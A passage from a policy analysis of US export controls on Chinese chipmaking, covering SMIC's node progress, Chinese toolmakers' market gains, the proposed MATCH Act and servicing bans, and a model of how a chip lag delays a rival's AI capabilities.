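Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC can still improve without EUV. By their estimate, N+4 could reach 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, about the same as TSMC's 5 nm process, and a later N+5 could reach 163.6 million by moving some of the wiring to the back of the chip. They describe each change as plausible but expect the combination to be harder and take longer than the move from N+2 to N+3. If SMIC nevertheless kept to its two-year pace, N+4 would arrive in late 2027. TSMC was making 5 nm chips for Huawei in 2020, so SMIC would reach that density at least seven years after TSMC.

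## Do export controls slow the spread of chipmaking or speed it up?

Export controls have probably both slowed the spread of chipmaking and sped it up. They stop SMIC from buying the machines that TSMC uses, but they also give Chinese chipmakers a reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which they used to avoid. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese firms greatly increased their share of the world market for some kinds of chipmaking tool, though they won almost none of the market for lithography. The net effect is unknown, because China had set out to replace foreign suppliers before the controls began, and nobody can observe how fast that effort would have gone without them.

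### Why controls could work either way

Earlier followers learned a lot from toolmakers' engineers, who help plan fabs and train their staff. In *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that before October 2022 this help sometimes included contract research on advanced processes for Chinese customers. The 2022 rules stopped Americans from giving such help at advanced fabs. According to the policy journal American Affairs, the three largest US toolmakers (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) had to pull their American staff out of SMIC, the DRAM maker CXMT and the flash-memory maker YMTC.

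The rules also aimed to stop China from building substitutes. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists cutting Chinese toolmakers off from Western components as one of the rules' goals. According to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, Hu Qili, the minister of information industry, argued in 2000 that China could not build a chip industry in isolation, and noted that South Korea's chipmakers had grown by working with American and Japanese firms.

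The argument that controls help China is mainly that they give Chinese toolmakers customers. A new tool improves when engineers run it on real wafers and report its faults, but the fab that tries it first loses chips. Suppose a Chinese tool performs 20 of a chip's steps and leaves 99.5% of chips unharmed at each one, while a foreign tool leaves 99.9% unharmed. A fab that chooses the Chinese tool gets about 8% fewer working chips. Few fabs would accept that if they could buy the foreign tool. If another government blocks the sale, they have to accept it, and the Chinese toolmaker gets the experience it needs to improve its tool.

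Chinese companies had a similar reason to avoid domestic chips. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the government pressed them for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. The risk of losing access to foreign chips gave them a new reason to switch.

Fear of controls was enough to make some firms start replacing American technology. In April 2018 the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications firm, from American chips. The next year YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its supply chain, though no significant US controls applied to it at that point. More than 800 people from the company and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time, according to a Nikkei Asia report that Allen cites.

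Export controls can do both at once. A fab can lose output this year while its Chinese tool supplier gains a customer whose complaints will lead to better tools in five years. Early damage to Chinese chipmakers is therefore weak evidence that the controls won't speed up Chinese chipmaking later, and rising sales of Chinese tools don't show that the controls failed.

### What changed after October 2022

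Chinese chipmakers ran into trouble soon after the 2022 export controls. In the first two months of 2023, China's chip output was 17% lower than a year earlier, according to the Stimson Center's *The "Chokepoint" Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*. YMTC was reportedly laying off 10% of its workforce, and SMIC warned that a $7.6 billion plant might start mass production one or two quarters late. SMIC's warning is the best evidence of the three that the controls were responsible, because the company blamed difficulty getting key equipment. Chip sales were falling worldwide in early 2023, so at least part of the fall in output had other causes.

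Chinese toolmakers did well in the same period. The table gives their share of world sales, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calculated from revenue that companies reported to TechInsights.

| Tool | What it does | Chinese share, 2024 | Change since 2019 (percentage points) | Largest supplier country, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry stripping | removes the light-sensitive film | 35% | +17 | China and Japan, 35% each |
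| Dry etch | cuts the printed pattern into the wafer | 11% | +9 | United States, 59% |
| Physical vapour deposition | adds thin films, mostly metals | 10% | +9 | United States, 86% |
| Chemical vapour deposition | adds thin films from gases | 7% | +6 | United States, 78% |
| Atomic layer deposition | adds films one layer of atoms at a time | under 1% | none | – |
| Lithography | prints the pattern | close to zero | close to zero | Netherlands, 79% |

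Some of the gains came right after the controls, as one would expect if the 2022 rules pushed Chinese fabs towards domestic tools. In tools that polish wafers flat, the Chinese share rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023. Piotech, a Chinese maker of deposition tools, won nearly all its share of chemical vapour deposition in the last two years of the data. The gain in dry stripping came at least partly from an acquisition. China got much of that technology in 2016, when the Chinese company Beijing E-Town bought the leading supplier, an American firm called Mattson Technology.

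Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market can also rise without any fab changing its supplier, if China buys a larger share of the world's equipment. Allen estimates that in 2023 Chinese toolmakers had 3.2% of the world market and 9.6% of the Chinese market. If they sold almost only at home, China bought about a third of the world's equipment that year (3.2 ÷ 9.6). If it had bought only a quarter, the same 9.6% would have given them 2.4% of the world market. China's purchases had been growing fast, so some of the gain in world share comes from a bigger home market, but that is unlikely to account for the roughly fivefold rise in their share of dry etch.

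CSET's data don't include the location of each sale, so they can't show how far fabs inside China switched suppliers. They also leave out tools that a conglomerate makes only for itself. CSET thinks the controls almost certainly increased demand for Chinese tools, and the timing supports that, but state subsidies grew over the same years and the data can't separate the two effects.

Research spending is harder to interpret. Allen collected the published research budgets of the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers, which had been growing extremely fast since 2015 but grew somewhat more slowly after 2021. That doesn't fit a simple story in which the controls set off a boom. Allen suggests that the controls of 2018 to 2020 raised Chinese interest in local tools without blocking foreign help, so that by 2022 there was little interest left to add, while the newer rules did make foreign help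 harder to get. He also suggests that Chinese fabs may have temporarily bought fewer domestic tools because they were busy stockpiling foreign ones. Growth may also have slowed simply because fast growth rates usually fall as a budget gets bigger.

The eight firms are also an incomplete sample, because the lithography company SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking subsidiaries don't publish such figures. Huawei filed a patent on EUV lithography in 2022, and if the controls caused a surge of secret research there, Allen's data wouldn't include it. Research budgets and patents are also only signs of effort, since a toolmaker can double its spending and still fail to sell a working machine.

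### What China planned before the controls

China's government already wanted to replace foreign chip technology well before the United States restricted it. A 2006 plan called for self-sufficiency. In September 2014 the government founded the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, and a year later an official roadmap set targets for chipmaking tools. Chinese suppliers were to provide half of the equipment for 90–32 nm processes by 2020 and 30% for 20–14 nm processes by 2025. China was also to make its own immersion DUV machines before 2025 and its own EUV machines before 2030.

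The growth of Chinese toolmakers after 2022 could have come from a plan that was already under way. To measure what the controls added, researchers would need to know how the plan would have gone without them, but no comparable country had the same plan without facing controls.

China's tool industry is behind the targets the roadmap set in 2015, which is rough evidence that the controls did not speed it up a great deal. Chinese toolmakers supplied between 9.6% and 15% of the equipment bought in China in 2023 (the higher figure is an estimate by the research firm Bernstein), and China's own immersion machines missed their deadline. Bernstein found in September 2024 that China would probably beat its targets for chip design and manufacturing but might miss those for equipment and materials. However, the targets may have been unrealistic, so China could miss them and still be further along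 than it would have been without the controls.

Allen also compares industries. The United States put no export controls on the equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the cells and the equipment. In electric cars, Tesla's Shanghai factory gets more than 95% of its parts locally, and Tesla's Chinese suppliers now also serve its competitors. Bernstein's review showed that China's progress across the chip industry depended on how complex each technology was, not on how strictly other countries controlled it. These comparisons show that China can catch up quickly without controls to provoke it. They are weak evidence about the effect of controls, because governments chose to control the technologies that China found hardest, and China would be slowest in those even if the controls had done nothing.

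Supporters of the controls often make a similar mistake. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) credits them with denying China EUV machines and leaving Huawei with a fraction of the output of the American-led chip industry. IAPS's *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls* says they have significantly set back China's production of AI chips. The claim about EUV is well founded, but Huawei's small output shows how far China trails its rivals, and that gap was already wide before the controls.

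Export controls have probably slowed China at the leading edge and sped up its production of tools for older nodes. ASML would have sold EUV machines to China, so the controls kept SMIC from getting a tool it wanted for the newest nodes. YMTC started replacing American suppliers before any significant controls applied to it, most plausibly because of the cut-off of ZTE, and this helped Chinese makers of ordinary tools.

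### Who replaced the American suppliers

*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich, 2024) argues that American controls on toolmakers greatly strengthened Chinese efforts to "design out" American tools, which means replacing them with tools from other suppliers. It attributes this partly to the United States restricting its own companies more than its allies restricted theirs. The study belongs to a CSIS series that also covers "designing around" American products, which means developing technology that does not need them. The toolmakers Applied Materials and Onto Innovation funded the study, and both had a commercial interest in its conclusion that the United States should limit further unilateral controls.

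When a Chinese fab replaces an American tool with a Chinese one, every foreign government loses leverage. If the fab buys a Japanese tool instead, the United States loses leverage but Japan gains it, and China is no more self-sufficient than before. Reinsch and colleagues report that Chinese suppliers and non-American foreign suppliers both gained Chinese customers, so not every sale that an American company loses makes China more self-sufficient.

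American toolmakers' revenues don't yet show much loss. By Allen's count, the three largest companies' revenue from China grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). He thinks Chinese chipmakers were buying early because they expected stricter controls. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, both said Chinese customers would probably buy less soon because they were struggling to absorb what they had bought. So we can't tell from sales up to 2024 whether Chinese fabs intend to keep buying American tools.

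Another of Allen's measures shows a clearer effect. The ratio of the three companies' equipment sales in China to the value of such equipment exported to China from the United States rose from 1.6 in 2021 to 3.1 in 2024, so the companies were shipping a much larger share of their Chinese sales from factories in other countries. Industry sources told him that many firms first did this to avoid rules that applied only to exports from the United States. Some Chinese customers now insist that their suppliers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

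Critics of the controls also argue that American firms will innovate less if they lose Chinese revenue. According to the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the CSIS study *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024) found no negative effect across thirty firms. The study is good evidence against immediate harm but weak evidence about the 2030s, because it came out only two years after the October 2022 rules and a new generation of tools takes longer than that to develop. Record sales to China in those years would also have hidden any harm from lost revenue.

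In the same CSIS series, *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (Reinsch and Junusova, 2025) argues that the controls push China to develop its own electronic design automation tools, the software engineers use to lay out and check chips. It reports that the American share of world revenue from chip design fell from over 50% in 2015 to 46% in 2020. That decline came before the 2022 rules and concerns revenue from designing chips, not sales of design software, so it can't show that American software firms lost customers because of the controls.

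### When stricter controls backfire

Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Jiho Yoon and co-authors, *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026), in which overly strict controls backfire. The following example, which is much simpler and not from that paper, shows how this can happen.

Suppose Chinese fabs spend $5 billion a year on one kind of etching tool and buy foreign ones whenever they can. A Chinese company could develop a substitute for $2 billion and would make a 20% profit on its sales. If the controls block a share s of the fabs' purchases, the company can sell to that part of the market:

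profit over five years = 5 × $5 billion × 20% × s = $5 billion × s

The company covers its development cost if controls block at least 40% of purchases. If they block 30%, some fabs go without tools and no Chinese substitute appears. Blocking 60% does more damage at first but gives the company a reason to develop its tool. Once the tool works well, the company may also win customers who could still buy foreign ones.

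If the controls also block foreign components and so raise the development cost to $4 billion, the company needs 80% of the market to break even, so a control covering 60% of the market no longer backfires. The 2022 rules tried to do this by restricting parts for Chinese toolmakers.

The effect of export controls also depends on who pays to develop the tools. If the Chinese government would fund a tool anyway, the company develops it whether the controls are strict or loose, and loosening them only gives the fabs more foreign tools in the meantime. Allen takes a similar view, noting that AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received Big Fund money in 2015 and that its rival Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. He concludes that no change in American policy would persuade China to give up its plans, and that half measures have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and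 few of the benefits.

Allen's argument is convincing about China's goals but less so about its pace. A government can have a fixed aim and still spend more on it when it feels threatened. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) estimates a model of competing foundries in which the best subsidy depends on the risk of trade disruption and is low when that risk is low. A government that expects other countries to cut it off therefore has more reason to subsidise its own industry. Which tools Chinese fabs use also matters, because subsidies can fund a tool's development but can't replace a customer who uses it every day. CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* argues that the controls did not change China's policy but no doubt accelerated its efforts.

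### The fight over the MATCH Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the MATCH Act on 22 April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). The bill's sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence authorisation act. The bill would give allies 150 days to match American controls, and Washington could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days. If an ally still had not matched the controls, the United States would claim authority over that ally's machines that contain any American technology.

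The March draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) would control chipmaking equipment that neither China nor any other "country of concern" makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This should reduce the risk of a backfire, because these are the tools that China would take longest to replace. But the test applies as of the day the bill becomes law, and the draft lists all immersion DUV machines regardless of performance, so the controls on those machines would not end automatically if China learned to make good ones.

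The draft covers a broader set of fabs. It would deny equipment and servicing to any fab that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei or Hua Hong owns or has ever owned, and to Chinese toolmakers, while exempting existing foreign-owned fabs in China. SMIC's 28 nm fabs would lose access along with its 7 nm lines. These restrictions go well beyond AI chips and would give Chinese toolmakers a captive market at the older nodes, where their products are already most competitive. The ban on components for Chinese toolmakers would counteract that advantage if allied governments enforced it.

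ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* predicts that the bill would make American controls almost impossible for a future president to reverse. But the March draft would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and five years may be too short to hold China back for long.

*Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. ASML has a lot of money at stake. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026) reports that its revenue from servicing machines in China is usually put at $1 billion to $1.5 billion a year, while up to $9 billion of total Chinese sales could be at risk. Dassen's comments to analysts in July 2024 suggest that ASML could recover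 some of this elsewhere. He said the company forecasts demand from the number of wafers the world needs, regardless of which country makes them. Sales elsewhere would not replace the servicing income, though, because those machines are already in China.

John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, replies that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. He and Dassen both expect Chinese competition, but they disagree about whether selling machines delays it or speeds it up. Selling gives Chinese engineers machines to study and copy, but it also takes customers away from SMEE. Dassen probably has the stronger case about incentives in lithography, because SMEE has hardly any customers at the advanced nodes. The ban could still hurt China overall, because SMIC could be short of machines for many years before SMEE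 could supply them.

The Dutch government has taken ASML's side. In Beijing on 25 November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said his government was focused on stopping the bill. The same day, a spokeswoman for one of its lead sponsors, Senator Pete Ricketts, said she expected it to be in the defence act. The Dutch would rather decide on licences case by case. ASML could also break Chinese law by obeying another country's. IO+ reports that a foreign firm that drops a Chinese contract to comply with another country's sanctions now risks severe punishment under decrees China issued this year.

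A similar dispute divided the Western allies during the Cold War, when they coordinated their controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) describes how Washington, frustrated with weak enforcement, imposed controls on its own allies, which caused political crises. The article argues that CoCom suffered from mistrust and violations even though conditions for cooperation were very favourable. Today's allies sell far more to China than CoCom's members sold to the Soviet Union, so they have more to lose by cooperating.

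### Why cutting off service works faster than cutting off sales

A sales ban affects only machines that Chinese fabs have not yet bought. They bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+, and CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough for three years of expansion. A sales ban would therefore hardly limit those two companies before about 2029, whereas a ban on servicing would immediately affect every machine in use.

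Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance. According to ChinaTalk, ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, keep full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines and replace parts. The lasers that produce light for DUV machines also wear out. Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan supply the replacements. If SMIC's machines drifted out of adjustment, its 7 nm chips would probably suffer before its 28 nm chips, because multi-patterning leaves little room for error between passes.

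Take a group of fabs with 300 machines in use and enough in storage to add 60 a year. A sales ban changes nothing in the first year, and the fabs end it with 360 machines. Now suppose a servicing ban makes every machine lose 2% of its useful output each month. After a year the 360 machines would do the work of about 280, and the fabs would have gone backwards despite their stockpile. (The 2% is only an illustration.)

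Estimates of what would happen to Chinese fabs if ASML left vary widely. ChinaTalk mentions experts who think all of ASML's machines there would stop working within a year, while IO+ expects only lower yields within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk itself doubts that the fabs would stop. Most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and would still be there. Chinese firms such as Beijing RSLaser could try to supply lasers, and unauthorised sellers already trade in copied parts. Fabs could also take parts from machines they have in storage.

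American toolmakers have been barred from servicing their machines in China's advanced fabs since October 2022. SMIC still uses American tools it bought before then, yet it has brought N+2 and N+3 into production. A complete halt within a year of a Dutch withdrawal therefore looks unlikely. But a Dutch withdrawal would probably disrupt production more than the American one did. Dutch and Japanese engineers kept working in these fabs after the Americans left, and China has good substitutes for some American etching and deposition tools. It has no comparable substitute for ASML's immersion machines.

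The House draft defines servicing broadly enough to cover remote software updates, staff training and maintenance advice. It also gives Chinese fabs time to buy spare parts and hire technicians. With the extension, up to 240 days could pass between the bill becoming law and the American ban on foreign servicing, on top of the months Congress has debated it in public. Agencies that ask for the extension must report what they have done to prevent stockpiling, but fabs that have been buying ahead of controls for years have probably started stockpiling already.

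## How much control is left when a rival can make chips a few generations behind?

How much control is left depends on what the control is for. A government that wants its own companies to train the largest AI models still gains a lot from a five-year lead in chipmaking, especially if the rival also has far fewer chips. If it wants to keep the rival from ever building a model with a particular dangerous ability, the same lead delays the rival by roughly one to four years on current estimates. The government has almost no control over the simple chips that run motors, sensors and household appliances, because factories in many countries already make them at mature nodes.

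### How a lag in chips becomes a delay in AI

Developers train an AI model by adjusting it on example data, and the largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ calculations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Reaching a given level of ability gets cheaper over time, partly because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and partly because better training methods need fewer calculations for the same result.

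A rival with old chips can still use new algorithms. To illustrate how much that helps, suppose its chips are L years behind. Each year, chips do h times as many calculations per dollar, and the number of calculations needed for a given ability falls by a factor of a.

Suppose the leader first reaches some ability in year 0, using one unit of calculation. By year t, better algorithms have cut the requirement to 1 ÷ aᵗ units. The rival spends as much as the leader did, but its chips are only as good as the leader's were L years earlier, so it gets h^(t−L) units. It reaches the ability when it has as much as it needs:

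h^(t−L) = 1 ÷ aᵗ

Taking natural logarithms (ln) of both sides and solving for t gives the delay:

delay = L × ln h ÷ (ln h + ln a)

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses h = 1.3 and a = 3. With those rates and a five-year lag, the delay is 1.31 ÷ 1.36, or about one year. The rival's chips are 3.7 times worse per dollar (1.3⁵), but one year of better algorithms makes up a factor of three. If algorithms did not improve, a would be 1, ln a would be 0, and the delay would be the full five years.

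A rival usually has fewer chips as well as worse ones. If it has s times fewer, the shortfall adds to the top of the fraction:

delay = (L × ln h + ln s) ÷ (ln h + ln a)

With ten times fewer chips, the delay in the example rises from about 1 year to about 2.7.

### What recent estimates of the rates imply

*Chip performance per dollar*, a recent analysis from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). That is 1.49 times a year, faster than 1.3 times. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but does roughly 200 times as much work.

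The rate for algorithms is much less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, from a 2024 study. A newer paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), combines 1,324 test scores from 179 models into a single scale of ability. It uses three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with extra calculation when the training recipe stays the same, and credits the rest of the industry's progress to algorithms. Its central estimate is that the calculation needed to reach a given ability falls sixfold each year.

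That figure depends on only twelve Llama models. The three families gave rates of four, five and twenty times a year, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues trust the highest rate least because they can't explain why extra calculation seemed to help the models in that family so little.

The table applies these rates to a rival five years behind, with h = 1.49.

| Yearly fall in calculations needed (a) | Source of the rate | Delay, equal spending | Delay, ten times fewer chips |
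|---|---|---|---|
| 1× (no progress) | Low end, Ho and colleagues | 5.0 years | 10.8 years |
| 2× | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 3× | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1.3 years | 2.9 years |
| 6× | Central estimate, Ho and colleagues | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 50× | High end, Ho and colleagues | 0.5 years | 1.0 year |

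Uncertainty about hardware matters much less. At a = 6 and equal spending, the delay ranges only from 0.7 to 1.1 years across Epoch AI's whole interval for h.

At the formula's central rates, each extra year of lag in chipmaking delays the rival by about two months, while halving its number of chips delays it by about four. Keeping SMIC from its next node for another year may therefore matter less than limiting how many 7 nm-class wafers it can make. Low yields have the same effect as limiting wafers, because they reduce the number of working chips.

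### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a lag in chipmaking as an equal lag in chip performance, but AI chips also improve through better design. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, attributes the growth in performance to both semiconductor manufacturing improvements, such as more transistors, and designs specialised for AI. A rival with good chip designers could get part of that growth on an old process, so being five years behind in manufacturing could mean being less than five years behind in performance. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory would widen the performance lag.

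It also assumes that both sides learn of new algorithms at the same time. If the leader kept its methods secret for half a year, the rival's delay would grow by about five months at a = 6. But the rival may not need to train a model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the best openly released models take up about a terabyte, so a thief could carry a model of that size away on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, but a few are enough to run it. If a company publishes a dangerous model or loses it to thieves, the delay disappears, though a rival with few chips still can't run as many copies as the leader.

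Perhaps the most important assumption is that better algorithms help everyone equally, however much computing power they have. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models with older and newer methods. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the Transformer, the design that replaced it and underlies today's chatbots. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times as much, and the extrapolated gap at the scale of 2017's models was about 77 times. Most of the other improvements they tested gave small gains of about the same factor at every scale.

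An earlier study estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scales. If most new methods help only in very large training runs, the computing needed for an old ability falls more slowly than the table assumes. If the rival's true rate were 3 instead of 6, its delay with a tenth as many chips would be 2.9 years instead of 2.0.

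This probably matters more for a small company than for China, because a country with a tenth of the leader's computing power would still train at a scale where most of these methods work. The models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has, and the larger figures are extrapolations.

### Staying ahead while both sides improve

A government that only wants to stay ahead can ignore the date on which its rival reaches any particular ability. If both sides use the same new algorithms, those gains cancel out, and the gap in computing depends only on the chips:

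gap = h^L × s

At Epoch AI's rate of improvement, a five-year lag makes the rival's chips about 7 times worse per dollar. If the rival also has a tenth as many chips, its total computing power is about 73 times smaller. This gap stays the same as long as the lag and the shortfall in chips do.

On Ho and colleagues' scale of ability, a factor of 73 in computing is worth 0.72 units by their average estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.56 units above its GPT-4.5, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so the rival would be about 1.3 years behind. The lag ranges from 0.9 to 1.6 years, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the value of extra computing. The ten best models in late 2025 were within about 0.2 units of each other, so the rival would fall well outside the leading group, but its models would have been state of the art fairly recently.

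The rival can keep even that position only if its supply of chips grows as fast as the leader's. Computing used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). Better chips account for a factor of about 1.5 a year, and larger budgets and longer runs account for the remaining factor of roughly three. A country that depends on a few factories would struggle to triple its output of AI chips every year.

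In the extreme case, where the rival's computing is completely frozen, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms alone would still raise its models' ability by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5), a little over half the pace of the frontier. The rival would fall further behind every year but keep gaining abilities that the leader had already reached. A control can therefore preserve the leader's advantage without preventing the rival from reaching a given capability.

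### Chips that need no advanced factory

The processor that runs a washing machine or a drone's motors does a small, fixed job that doesn't require the newest node. A rival a few generations behind can already make such chips, and so can many other countries. The rival reached the required level long ago, so the delay in the formula is zero.

Russia's war against Ukraine offers some evidence of what denying such chips can do. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that export controls had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He was defending his own government's policy and gave no figures. If he was right, the controls hindered Russia's arms makers, but they could still find substitute chips in ordinary kitchen appliances.

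Governments that want safety features in control chips would therefore need a means other than denying rivals the technology. They could ban products without those features from their own markets, as they do with unsafe cars. That would protect their own consumers but wouldn't bind a rival's army or domestic industry. Denying technology might still limit a rival's ability to train the AI model that steers a drone, since training may take thousands of advanced processors even if the chips on board are cheap.

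### Fixed and moving control lines

A control line marks the technology that a rival may not buy. Governments can fix it at one node or keep moving it forward so that it stays a set distance behind the leading edge.

Before 2022 the United States used a moving line in practice, although its agencies denied that this was policy. In March 2001 the under secretary of commerce for export administration told GAO that officials used licences to keep China's chip industry at least two generations behind, or about three to four years. A Defense Department official agreed. This goal was not in the regulations. In response to a draft of GAO's 2002 report, the Departments of Commerce, Defense and State all said that the goal did not exist, and Commerce added that none of its policy-level officials had described it to GAO. But Commerce also wrote in its comments that it limited certain equipment exports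 to two generations behind.

GAO's account is probably right. The under secretary confirmed the practice again in January 2002, after leaving office, and people in the industry told GAO they had seen it applied. Twenty years later, Sullivan described the earlier approach as a "sliding scale" that kept the United States only a couple of generations ahead.

The practice didn't achieve its aim, because China's best fab was only about one generation behind by 2002. One reason was that Chinese buyers could turn to suppliers in other countries when American licences were refused or delayed. In May 1998 the Commerce Department stopped the American firm Emcore from selling a deposition machine to a Chinese research institute, which then bought a similar one from Aixtron of Germany. In 2001 SMIC cancelled an order with ETEC, another American firm, because the licence was taking too long, and bought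 from a Swedish supplier instead. Commerce later approved the sale of a more advanced ETEC machine to SMIC. Of the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum on such exports, only the United States worried about China buying chipmaking tools.

Enforcement was also weak. Licences often limited what the buyer could make with a machine, but American officials in China had not checked any chipmaking equipment in the previous five years. These failures are weak evidence about whether a moving line is a good idea, because a fixed line would have failed for the same reasons.

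Export controls gained a fixed threshold in December 2020, when the Commerce Department put SMIC on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain exports. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* explains that officials would by default refuse licences for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below. That wording seems not to cover tools that a fab can also use at older nodes, and SMIC was shipping 7 nm-class chips by 2022.

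On 16 September 2022, about three weeks before the October rules, Sullivan said that the sliding scale no longer suited the strategic environment and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. The October rules fixed the threshold for logic at 16/14 nm, a generation that is now twelve years old. With the leading edge at 2 nm, the sliding scale would allow China tools for 5 nm, which TSMC makes with EUV machines.

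If a fixed limit on sales stopped a rival at one node, its lag in chipmaking would grow by a year every year. But at the central rates, its delay in reaching any new ability would grow by only about two months a year, provided it could buy as many chips as the leader. The old two-generation gap of three to four years would delay it by roughly seven to nine months. SMIC's progress to 7 nm without EUV suggests that a limit on sales does not hold a rival exactly at that limit.

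Officials who aim for the largest possible lead have no way to tell when it is big enough, which makes it hard to decide whether another round of controls is worth the business it gives to Chinese toolmakers. But the two-generation target had no better basis. GAO found that neither Commerce nor Defense had analysed how much of a lead American security required, and that the government had not completed a study since 1987 of which tools foreign firms could supply.

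Barnett considers a ban on training above a set number of calculations. As algorithms improve, that limit would have to fall, rather than rise with the frontier, to keep the same ability out of reach. If algorithms cut the computing needed by a factor of six each year, a limit of 10²⁶ calculations would have to fall to about 5 × 10²³ within three years. At a factor of three each year, it would have to fall to about 4 × 10²⁴.

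Fixed performance limits on finished chips have the opposite problem, because ordinary products eventually cross them. Rahman's doubling time implies that a limit set at the speed of today's best AI chip would, in 2.3 years, cover a new chip only half as fast as the best one then on sale. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes the same problem with rules for AI models, where a threshold meant for today's frontier soon covers much smaller companies. He prefers rules that apply to the leading firms, whatever they build. That may work for firms a government can regulate, but it can't apply such rules to a rival's firms.

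### Is governing the frontier enough?

Some researchers think a shrinking delay is tolerable. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) study a proposed security processor that would let AI chips prove how their owners use them. They accept that better algorithms will let smaller computers reach any given ability. But they argue that the same algorithms also make the largest computers more useful, so whoever owns those will stay ahead and can use stronger models to defend against weaker ones. International rules would only have to cover the "ever-moving frontier".

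*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the same process as two effects. An access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect raises what every actor can achieve with its budget. In the paper's example, the largest investor reaches a new capability first, and by the time a second investor with a moderate budget reaches it, the first has moved well beyond it.

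Ball adds a practical reason to concentrate on the frontier. Few firms work there, and new dangers are likely to appear there first, so governments get a preview of what many others will soon have. The preview may be short, because Ball expects an expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that algorithmic progress could eventually defeat any control based on computing. He cites estimates that the computing needed for a given ability falls by between 3 and 60 times a year, and he classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Once a method is published, nobody can make the world's researchers forget it, whereas factories can close and governments can seize machines. Barnett expects control of new chip production to be easier to keep, partly because new manufacturing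 processes have historically taken decades to mature. If he is right, governments could lose much of their leverage over AI even while a few companies still made all the best chips.

If a model takes 10,000 chips to train today, and hardware and algorithms keep improving by factors of 1.3 and 3 a year, one chip could do the same job in the same time after about seven years. With factors of 1.49 and 6, it would take about four years. Gundlach and colleagues' results make both estimates doubtful, because gains at very large scales may not carry over to a single chip, which also has limited memory. But a monitoring scheme that covers only clusters of more than 1,000 chips would fail much earlier, missing the same training run after about one or two years.

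A lead in AI gives a government time to prepare defences, but it has to use that time. Whether Aarne and Petrie's argument holds up against this objection therefore depends partly on how long the defences take to build. If a new model can find flaws in widely used software, defenders with early access might repair most of them before a rival has a similar model two years later. If the danger requires new vaccine factories or replacing industrial equipment, two years may be too short.

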